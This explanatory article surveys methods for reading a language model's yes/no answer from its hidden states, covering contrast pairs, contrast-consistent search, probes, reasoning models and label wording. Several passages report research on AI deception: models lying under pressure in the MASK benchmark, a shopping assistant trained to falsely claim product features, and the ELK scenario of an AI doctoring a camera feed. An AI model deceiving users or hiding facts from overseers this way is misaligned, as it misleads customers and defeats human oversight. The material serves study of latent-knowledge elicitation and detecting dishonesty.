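# Reading a language model's answer to a yes/no question from answer-appended prompts

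## Why a model's stated answer and its internal answer can differ

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Anyone can ask it a yes/no question and read the answer it writes. A researcher with access to the network's internals can also append "Yes" to the question, run that text through the model, do the same with "No", and compare the numbers the network computes in the two runs. Each of these texts, a question followed by one candidate answer, is an answer-appended prompt. The comparison sometimes indicates a different answer from the written one. Since 2022, researchers have been trying to establish when that happens and whether the internal reading is better than the written answer.

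### One question on its way through a model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the central method in this field, uses "Is 22+59=237?" as an example of a question with a well-defined answer. The sum is 81, so the answer is No.

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. That score is the token's logit. A standard formula turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

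$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "Yes" gets a logit of 3 after the question and "No" gets 2. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so "Yes" is $e^{3-2}$, or about 2.7, times as probable as "No". Only the difference between the two logits, which researchers call the margin, matters for the choice. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

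Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer revises that vector, drawing on the vectors of the other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and the results are the logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, therefore write the margin between "Yes" and "No" as

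$$m = u^{\top} h_L$$

where $h_L$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the weights for the two words. If the model may answer only "Yes" or "No" and always outputs the likelier word, its answer is just the sign of $m$. A vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers has shrunk to one number, and then to one bit. Information about 22+59 that lies along some other direction in the vector, or that an earlier layer held and a later one dropped, has no effect on the word that comes out.

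To look for such information, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\theta^{\top} h + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $\theta$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the usual version a researcher collects many questions with known answers, appends an answer to each, and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Given the hidden state at the end of "Is 22+59=237? No", a good probe should then return a number close to 1. Success of this kind shows that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter.

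### How the output can be worse than the information behind it

A model sometimes gives a false answer because it has no better one internally. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123. The correct product is 152,643, and GPT-3 got it wrong because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Similarly, if a model gets 22+59 wrong because it has not learned addition well enough, a probe has no better answer to find. The relevant cases here are those where training or the prompt pushes the output away from information the network does contain.

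Imitation is one such push. Models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, including its errors, so where an error is common, the false continuation is also the probable one. Lin and colleagues call the result an imitative falsehood and wrote 817 questions to provoke it. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version produced a true but useless remark about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models reversed this last pattern. These results don't show that the models had the true answer internally, and Lin and colleagues thought that question was hard to settle with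 the tools of 2021.

Training on human ratings can also push a model's stated answer away from its internal one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly follows the first stage of training, people score a model's outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that score well. The scores depend on what raters like and what they can check. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B that told customers whether a product had the feature they wanted. Before the feedback training, it claimed that the feature was present in 11.8% of the cases where its information showed the feature was absent, and in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information. After training for customer satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature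 and treated the probability of the first answer token as its belief. They conclude that the training weakened the link between the model's claims and the facts more than it confused the model about the facts. However, their measure of belief is itself an output probability, so the experiment compares two outputs of one model and doesn't examine its hidden states.

Even without further training, a prompt can lead a model to answer falsely by setting up a role in which a false statement is the fitting continuation. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on the same facts, both in neutral questions and in a prompt that gave the model a reason to misstate them. They counted a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answer. Among the ten models in their main listing, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those were the leading models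 of early 2025, and the rates may not carry over to their successors. Comparing the two answers distinguishes a model that lacks a fact from one that states the fact in one setting and denies it in another.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to play a role. The research group EleutherAI has experimented on "quirky" models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when the name is "Alice". A quirky model for addition might answer the same question, "Is 22+59=237?", with "Yes" for Bob and "No" for Alice. The experimenter knows in advance which answer to distrust.

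### Three ways to get an answer, and the access each needs

The simplest way to get a model's answer to a yes/no question is to let the model write it, which anyone who can send it text can do. A second way is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token before the model writes anything. This requires the logits or probabilities, which some commercial services return for the most likely tokens and others withhold. A third way is to append each candidate answer to the question in turn and read the hidden states. This requires access to the model's internals, so in practice the weights must be public or the developer must cooperate. Most published experiments therefore use open-weight models, often small ones, and whether their findings hold for the strongest closed systems is largely extrapolation.

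Villuri and colleagues compared the three levels of access on one task, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each of 1,200 trials, the model had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained a single edit that made it invalid. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples and gave it one prompt at a time, without a pair of appended answers, so the study tests access more than the paired method.

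| Way of getting the answer | Access needed | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer (accuracy) | Text output | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Margin between YES and NO (AUC) | Logits or token probabilities | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe (AUC) | Hidden states | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smallest model wrote YES on every trial, so its written answers carried no information about validity. Its margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it never fell below zero, where the output would have switched to NO. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the apparently hidden knowledge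 in this task was already in the logits, and that the probe added between 0.008 and 0.076 to the AUC. A probe on the hidden states for the conclusions alone reached 0.817, so some of the original probe's success came from invalid conclusions that looked odd even without the premises.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a much wider gap. They asked three open-weight models about 1,700 questions on obscure facts, such as who manufactured a given vehicle or wrote a given book, and sampled up to 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. One method was a probe on the model's hidden state for the question with the answer appended. The other methods used only output probabilities, and the best of them was to ask the model whether a proposed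 answer was correct and use the probability of "True" as the score. The probe scored higher than the other methods for every model and every type of fact. Its average relative advantage was 40%, but it was only 14% for Llama, compared with 57% for Gemma.

The fault that Villuri and colleagues diagnosed cannot explain this gap, because a constant bias towards "True" affects every candidate answer to a question equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The gap more likely arises because choosing among many plausible names for a little-known fact is a different task from checking a conclusion against premises given in the prompt.

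One of their examples also shows that a probe can rank the right answer first without classifying it as true. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma's probability of "True" was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", while the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" clearly first. But the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

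Similar work now extends beyond factual truth. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with written classifications of whether a user's request calls for some external capability. To show that hidden states contain more than the model expresses on yes/no questions, a probe has to outperform the output probabilities as well as the written answer.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

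Before these experiments, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting at a model's information without relying on its stated answers, and gave the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video would look best to people. Some series keep the diamond safe, but others end with the diamond gone and a doctored camera feed that looks just as good. A system that predicts the doctored feed accurately must have represented the doctoring somewhere. The task is to train an additional component, the reporter, to use that information to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

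Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different reporters would do equally well when trained on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, but could disagree on hard ones. The direct translator converts what the system has represented into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. In Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, both reporters answer "Yes" while the diamond is in place. If the diamond is gone but the video hides this, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator still answers "Yes". Correct labels don't distinguish the reporters, because both give the same answers wherever the people supplying the labels are right. Where those people are wrong, training on their labels favours the simulator, which copies the mistake.

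A probe trained on labelled sums might detect whether a sum is correct, or whether a person would call it correct. These two properties match on sums the person can check, such as 22+59, and differ only on sums the person cannot check.

Burns and colleagues proposed training a probe without labels, using logical consistency instead. Exactly one of "Is 22+59=237? Yes" and "Is 22+59=237? No" is right, so a probe that tracks truth should give one text a high probability and the other a low one, with the two adding up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the hidden states that meets these conditions across many questions. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that would work even in the worst case, whereas Burns and colleagues treated elicitation as an empirical problem on which some progress is possible with current models.

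The proposal explicitly assumes that the model can evaluate the truth of the text in front of it and is actually doing so, but it leaves open exactly when these conditions hold. Consistency alone also does not rule out the human simulator, because what a typical person would say about a sum is also either "Yes" or "No" and never both.

### A working sense of "belief"

These papers all measure a model's beliefs, but at different levels of access. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when the prompt doesn't pressure it to say otherwise. Liang and colleagues use the probability of an answer token. Burns and colleagues, who put the word in quotation marks, use the hidden states. For hidden states, a workable definition of a belief is an internal state that tracks what the model takes to be true. Such a state should differ between "22+59=237" and "22+59=81",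 and it should stay the same when only the wording or the intended audience changes. In this sense, a quirky model that outputs "Yes" for Bob could still believe that the sum is wrong. Philosophers dispute whether any state of a language model should be called a belief. Tests of this working definition follow the description of the methods that produce the readings.

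## How a question is turned into a pair of answered prompts

A contrast pair consists of two answer-appended prompts that are identical except for the candidate answer. Let $T$ be a prompt template, $q$ a question, and $a$ and $b$ two answers, exactly one of which is right. The pair is

$$x^+ = T(q, a), \qquad x^- = T(q, b)$$

The researcher takes one hidden state from the model's run on each text. The rest of the method uses these two vectors, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

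### Building a pair from a film review

Burns and colleagues illustrate the construction with the task of classifying a one-line film review, "I loved this movie.", as positive or negative. A template turns the review into a question that names both labels. The researcher then appends each label to a separate copy of the question, producing two prompts.

| Half | Text shared by both halves | Appended answer | Is the answer right? |
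|---|---|---|---|
| $x^+$ | Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative? | positive | Yes |
| $x^-$ | Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative? | negative | No |

The full template also puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. Depending on the model, a space, a line break or a special separator token comes between the question and the answer.

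The plus sign in $x^+$ means only that its label comes first in the researcher's list. Here that label is "positive", but in the experiments on film and product reviews it was "negative", so $x^+$ is not necessarily the true or favourable half of the pair. Answers can also be whole sentences, as in PIQA, a dataset about physical common sense in which each candidate answer describes how to do something.

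Tasks with more than two classes must first be reduced to two choices. The AG News dataset sorts news articles into world politics, sports, business, and science and technology. For each article, Burns and colleagues drew one of the three wrong topics at random, then randomised whether the right or the wrong topic came first. For a report on a football match, both prompts might list business as choice 1 and sports as choice 2, with one prompt ending in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". They did the same with DBpedia, which has 14 categories. Without the random order, "choice 1" could be right every time, and a probe that only detected those words would get a perfect score.

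The converted task is easier than the original because guessing gets half the articles right instead of a quarter. The right topic has to be one of the two choices, so whoever builds the prompts must already know it, even though the probe never receives it as a label. If nobody knows an article's topic, a researcher would need to build the prompts differently, for example by asking a separate yes/no question for each topic.

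### What the pair holds constant

Both halves contain the same review and the same question, so the subject, the style and the difficulty of the case are the same in both. Burns and colleagues identify two main differences between the halves: which word comes at the end, and which text is true. A simplified model shows why this is useful. Suppose that the contributions to a hidden state simply add up:

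$$\phi(x_i^+) = s_i + w^+ + t_i v, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = s_i + w^- - t_i v$$

Here $s_i$ is everything the two halves of pair $i$ share, $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the effects of the two appended words, and $v$ is a direction that represents truth. The number $t_i$ is 1 if $x_i^+$ is the true half and −1 if it is the false one. Subtracting gives

$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = (w^+ - w^-) + 2t_i v$$

The appended answer words have the same effect in every pair, so mean normalization removes that effect, as long as each label is right about equally often. What remains points in one direction when the first answer is right and in the opposite direction when it is wrong.

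Real hidden states may not be such a simple sum, and anything else that changes with truth will end up in the same term. In the example, "positive" is the right answer, but it is also the more predictable word after "I loved this movie." In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) describe the ideal pair as two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, but they expect actual pairs to differ primarily in that feature.

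### Which token and which layer

A model has a hidden state for each token at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which one to read. In an autoregressive model, the type behind most current chatbots, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The two prompts in a pair have identical hidden states up to the appended answer, because their text is identical until then, so the researcher must read from the answer or a later token. Burns and colleagues used the last token of the text by default, which in their prompts was normally the last token of the answer.

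If a full stop follows the answer, the last token is the same in both halves of the pair, so any information it carries about the answer must have been passed along by the model. Schouten and Bloem compared the two positions in Llama-2-7B, at the middle of its 32 layers. On number comparisons, CCS had a median accuracy of 100% at the answer and 92% at the full stop, while on product reviews accuracy was almost equal at the two positions. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 71% at the answer and 85% at the full stop, with large differences between training runs.

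The choice between reading at the answer and reading at the full stop matters more for a simpler method that takes the direction along which the pair differences vary most. On statements about cities, this method scored 99% at the answer and 51% at the full stop; on product reviews, it scored 94% and 53%. At the full stop, some other feature evidently varied more than the right answer did.

Reading the last layer may add little to the logits, because that layer is the closest to the output. For two of their six models, T5 and UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues got better results from CCS in the middle layers than in the last one. The construction in current use is much the same. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) append "Yes" or "No" to "Is [claim] true?" and read the last token at one layer of a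 Llama 3.1 model. They chose the layer at which CCS worked best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This choice requires known answers, so the method involves a little supervision.

### Why an encoder has to see the answer

T5 and UnifiedQA have two parts. The encoder reads the input, with each token drawing on the text both before and after it, and the decoder uses the encoder's result to produce the output. Normally the question goes into the encoder and the answer comes out of the decoder. Researchers can keep that arrangement if they take the reading from the decoder, feeding the question to the encoder and each candidate answer to the decoder. But if they take the reading from the encoder, its hidden states are identical for both prompts in the pair, because it received the same question each time. Burns and colleagues therefore put the whole text, including the answer, into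 the encoder and gave the decoder an empty string.

For each model, they used either the encoder or the decoder, whichever gave CCS the lower training loss, a comparison that doesn't require labels. They used the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. The choice mattered for UnifiedQA when they put a series of absurdly answered questions before the prompt. Accuracy from the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as steeply as accuracy from the model's output, while accuracy from the encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix may have done less damage in the encoder because it is further from the output.

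### A test with the label in the middle

A hidden state read from the answer word at the end of the text could be little more than a copy of what the model was about to output there. Burns and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, an encoder-only model trained to fill in masked words. They put the label before the review, using the template "The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment:". They still read the hidden state of the last token, which was now the end of the review, where neither "positive" nor "negative" would be expected. On 1,000 Amazon reviews, 40% of which they held out for testing, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy.

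For comparison, they computed a score from the model's outputs at the same last token:

$$(\ell^+_{\text{pos}} - \ell^+_{\text{neg}}) - (\ell^-_{\text{pos}} - \ell^-_{\text{neg}})$$

Each $\ell$ is the logit for "positive" or "negative", and the superscript shows which half of the pair it comes from. After calibration, this score was right 71.6% of the time. The probe therefore doesn't have to read the label token, and CCS can work where the outputs are poor. But the outputs were poor by design, because a masked model gives its best guess at a label when a mask stands in the label's place, and this comparison used no masks. The test also covers only one model and one easy task.

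### Negations and single statements

A pair can also consist of a statement and its negation, such as "Grass is green." and "Grass is not green." Both texts end in a full stop, so the reading is not taken at an answer word. However, someone has to write a correct negation for every statement, which is harder than appending "No". For example, "All the shops are not open" could mean that none are open or that some are closed. Schouten and Bloem also replicated earlier results in which models encode truth together with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), so a direction found from negation pairs could mix the two. Yes/no pairs don't require written negations, but the words "Yes" and "No" have effects of their own.

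*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a different kind of pair for problems with several steps. Both texts contain an answer to an earlier step, right in one and wrong in the other, followed by the same question about the next step. Because every problem appears in both versions, a probe can't score well just by recognising hard problems.

A single statement such as "Grass is green." has no second text whose hidden state can be subtracted, so its own hidden state contains information about grass, colours and sentence length along with whatever the model represents about truth. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore much of this other information, and many supervised studies use single statements or unanswered questions. CCS cannot use them because its training conditions concern how the two halves of a pair relate.

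### What one pass through the model can contain

Each hidden state in a contrast pair comes from a single forward pass, one trip of the text through the model's layers. The number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. A model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, gets around this limit because each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result. If a model can reach an answer only in this way, that answer isn't in the hidden states of a prompt that contains just the question and a candidate answer.

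The effect of written reasoning on accuracy depends on the task. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared direct answers with written reasoning on 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% accuracy with direct answers and 69% with reasoning. On GSM8K, the figures were 9% and 85%. On Web of Lies, a set of yes/no puzzles about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 51%, which is close to guessing, to 92%. But reasoning added only five percentage points on judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and it lowered accuracy on film recommendations.

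These accuracies are for the model's outputs, and a probe on an appended answer might do better. Even so, Mehrafarin and Konstas give some evidence that the reasoning creates information that the direct run lacks. They replaced the last hidden state of the direct prompt with individual hidden states from the written reasoning. On average, 17% of the states from Llama's reasoning then led to the right answer. They also built a direction for each question from that question's own reasoning, using the correct answer to sort the useful states from the rest. Turning the direct prompt's last hidden state towards this direction raised average accuracy to 85%, but accuracy stayed at 46% when they averaged the directions over a task. The model can evidently use such a state when given one, but this doesn't mean that the state was already present in the direct run.

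The limit varies by model and prompt. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes tests on 43 benchmarks of what models can do without a chain of thought. Redwood Research also found that meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer immediately. Extra tokens, even irrelevant ones, give a model more positions at which to compute.

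A researcher can also include the reasoning steps in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues ran all their methods without a chain of thought, but their mathematics claims were solutions that language models had written earlier. Their probes could therefore use any steps in the solution, as well as what the model computed in one pass.

### Reading a model before it reasons

The limit causes the most trouble for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers have recently studied when such a model's answer becomes readable. Most of these studies use supervised probes on single texts, often labeled with the model's final answer, whether or not it is right.

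Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took readings at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They tested five ordinary chat models with up to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with two possible answers. Their probes predicted the model's final answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, the task that benefited most from written reasoning, the AUC was lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, as one would expect given the single-pass limit. In a further test on one reasoning model, they had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it by altering hidden states.

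Other studies did find early signals in reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning tokens, whether it would call an external tool. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse a request, with an AUC between 0.840 and 0.948. But choosing whether to refuse or use a tool may take much less computation than solving a puzzle, so these results don't carry over easily to difficult yes/no questions.

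*Why2Speak* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by taking readings at the same position in the prompt with thinking mode on and off. The model had to decide whether to intervene. With thinking off, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text alone. With thinking on, readings taken before the reasoning began showed little sign of the decision beyond what could be predicted from the text. Appending "Yes" straight after a question may therefore put a reasoning model in a different state from the one it is in when about to think.

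### Reading during and after the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token written so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, this probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

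*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce the early signal in a model with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. This was a weaker test, with a smaller model and a probe limited to 64 tokens at a time. The paper also found that, just before the model first mentioned an option it would not finally choose, the probe predicted that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer 30.3% of the time. A reading in the middle of the reasoning may therefore reflect the next option to be mentioned rather than a settled answer, although one control failed and the finding may not generalise.

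*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they reason. That seems right for easy questions and large models, but too strong as a general claim. Some probes in this literature also predict whether a model's answer will be correct rather than what the answer will be. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) both found early signals of correctness.

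The answer is much easier to find once the reasoning is complete. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained with and without a chain of thought. Without one, the answer became readable gradually and was clearest near the output. With the reasoning already in the text, it was readable at every layer. But by then the text may already state the conclusion, and a probe could be picking that up. Appending "Yes" and "No" after a finished chain of thought has the same problem. Both prompts would contain an argument for one of the answers, and the prompt whose appended answer agreed with that argument would look like the true one even if the argument was wrong.

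## Choosing answer words that describe the labels

A contrast pair ends in words, but most datasets store their answers as numbers. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, 0 stands for a negative review and 1 for a positive one. The numbers alone don't convey this, so whoever builds the prompts has to replace each one with words. Different wordings for the same number can lead to quite different answers.

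### From codes to words

Prompting researchers call this translation a verbalizer. The term comes from *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), which introduced pattern-exploiting training, a way to train a classifier from a few labelled examples. A pattern turns the input into a text with one blank, and the verbalizer assigns each label its own word from the model's vocabulary. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one pattern put "It was ___." before the review, and the verbalizer translated the ratings as "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".

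The model scores each of these words as a filler for the blank. If $P$ is the pattern, $v$ the verbalizer and $M(w \mid z)$ the model's score for word $w$ in the blank of text $z$, the probability of label $l$ for input $x$ is

$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{M(v(l) \mid P(x))}}{\sum_{l'} e^{M(v(l') \mid P(x))}}$$

This is the formula for next-token probabilities again, except that the sum runs over the label words and not the whole vocabulary.

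Schick and Schütze use three short reviews to show why labels without meaning are a problem. The first praises the best pizza the writer ever had and has label $l$. The second, "You can get better sushi for half the price", has label $l'$. The third calls a pizza average and not worth the price. It could share a label with the first review, because both are about pizza, or with the second, because both mention the price. Two examples aren't enough to determine its label, but a description of the task is. A descriptive label, which is a word that conveys the answer's meaning, supplies part of that description.

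Later work kept the term but loosened the definition. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) lets a verbalizer assign any natural-language expression to a label. *ALPET* (2025) still explains the idea with a film review and the words "great", "bad" and "okay". *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020) has the strictest requirement, that a label word should fit the blank if and only if its label is correct. "Good" and "great" don't quite meet it, since "It was good" also suits many five-star reviews.

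### One review in four translations

A dataset like IMDB codes the review "I loved this movie." as 1. A researcher could translate its two codes into answer words in at least four ways.

| Label words | Question after the review | Right answer | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | Is this review positive? | Yes | Judge the review, then compare the result with the question |
| positive / negative | Is this review positive or negative? | positive | Judge the review |
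| choice 1 / choice 2 | Choice 1: negative. Choice 2: positive. Which is right? | choice 2 | Judge the review, then find the number beside that judgement |
| A / B | A: negative. B: positive. Which is right? | B | Judge the review, then find the letter beside that judgement |

"Positive" and "negative" are easiest for the model because they mean the same thing whatever the question is. The meaning of "Yes" depends on the question. If the researcher asks whether a positive review is negative, the right answer is "No". But "Yes" always affirms something, whereas "choice 2" and "B" mean nothing without the list. To evaluate a prompt that ends in "B", the model has to find "positive" in the list and compare it with the review, all in one forward pass.

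Besides the review labels and the numbered choices, Burns and colleagues used "yes" and "no" for questions such as whether one text implies another. Numbers were convenient for news topics because the two candidate topics changed between articles. Fixed label words let a researcher build every pair in a dataset the same way and average over all prompts that end in the same word.

### When a synonym takes the probability

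Descriptive labels have a disadvantage when a researcher reads the answer from the model's output probabilities, because the same idea usually has several wordings and the model divides its probability among them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "Whirlpool bath", but the model also gives probability to "Bathtub", which is more common and isn't listed. As a result, the wrong option "Puddle" can get more probability than "Whirlpool bath" even when the model gives most of its probability to the right idea.

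The same thing happened with the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" scored higher. Even a small change in wording can matter. As explanations for why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as probable. The log probability of the bar closing was about −12 given either explanation. One remedy the researchers tested is to divide an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, which corrects for how rare the wording is.

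Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition could change an answer. Let $\hat{y}$ be the most probable of the listed answers and $y_2$ the runner-up. Unlisted wordings cannot affect the choice if

$$1 - \sum_{l} P(l \mid x) < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is all the probability that falls outside the list. If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", the total for "Puddle" would rise only to 0.45, still below 0.55.

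Listing the options in the prompt is the simplest way to reduce the leftover probability. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, listing the options without the question raised their combined probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question barely raised this total but improved accuracy. With letters as labels and one worked example, the options received almost all the probability in every model tested. Bare codes such as "B" therefore have an advantage over descriptive labels here, because they have few synonyms.

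However, answers were not always more accurate when the model put more probability on the listed options. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, both trained only to predict text, were most accurate when the prompt didn't list the options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were also trained to follow instructions, needed the list to do well, and the researchers recommend lettered options for such models. Current chat models are also trained to follow instructions, so they are probably more like the second group, although the experiments are old and covered only six models.

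Yes/no questions have a milder form of this problem, since "yes", "Yes" and "True" can all express the same answer and compete for probability. When Burns and colleagues listed UnifiedQA's most likely outputs on film reviews, "positive" and "negative" came first, but variants such as "Positive" and "Neg" also had high probabilities. Reading hidden states from answer-appended prompts avoids this competition because the researcher supplies the answer, so "Whirlpool bath" can't lose probability to "Bathtub". An odd wording may still affect the hidden state in other ways.

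### Labels longer than one token

Output probabilities also depend on how many tokens a label has. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Every factor is at most 1, so an extra token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. The usual fix is to average the log probabilities over the $k$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$:

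$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Burns and colleagues scored labels this way in their zero-shot baseline. The prompt contains no worked examples, and the baseline chooses the label word to which the model assigns the higher probability.

Averaging the log probabilities of a label's tokens can change which label wins. Suppose "positive" is a single token with a probability of 0.10, while "not positive" is two tokens, "not" with a probability of 0.20 and then "positive" with 0.40. The product for "not positive" is 0.08, so "positive" wins on raw probability. But the average log probability is −1.26 for "not positive" and −2.30 for "positive", so averaging makes "not positive" win. It isn't obvious which result is better, because averaging removes the penalty for length but can also favour a long label whose later tokens are easy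 to predict from its earlier ones.

Holtzman and colleagues got similarly mixed results with the largest GPT-3 model. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a passage. It lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 25.4% on TREC, where the model classifies questions by type. The researchers suggest that averaging may help because a label's length roughly indicates how rare it is. If so, averaging should work badly when length and rarity aren't correlated.

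One-token labels avoid the issue because averaging doesn't change their scores. "Choice 1" and "choice 2" are almost as safe. Both begin with the same word in the same context, which contributes equally to both scores, so only the numbers affect the comparison.

### Swapped and arbitrary labels

If a model uses the meaning of its label words, it should perform worse when "no" stands for yes. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick tested this on RTE, a dataset for judging whether one text implies another. They trained ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on small numbers of examples, using four kinds of label words: "yes" and "no"; words with similar meanings, such as "true" and "false"; arbitrary words, such as "cat" and "dog"; and reversed words, such as "no" when the first text implies the second and "yes" when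 it doesn't.

Both models learned fastest with "yes" and "no" and much more slowly with arbitrary or reversed words. For ALBERT, with 32 examples and its best template, the median accuracy with "yes" and "no" was 22.2 percentage points higher than with the same words reversed. With many arbitrary pairs, the models had difficulty reaching 60% accuracy even after 64 examples, although guessing would give about 50%.

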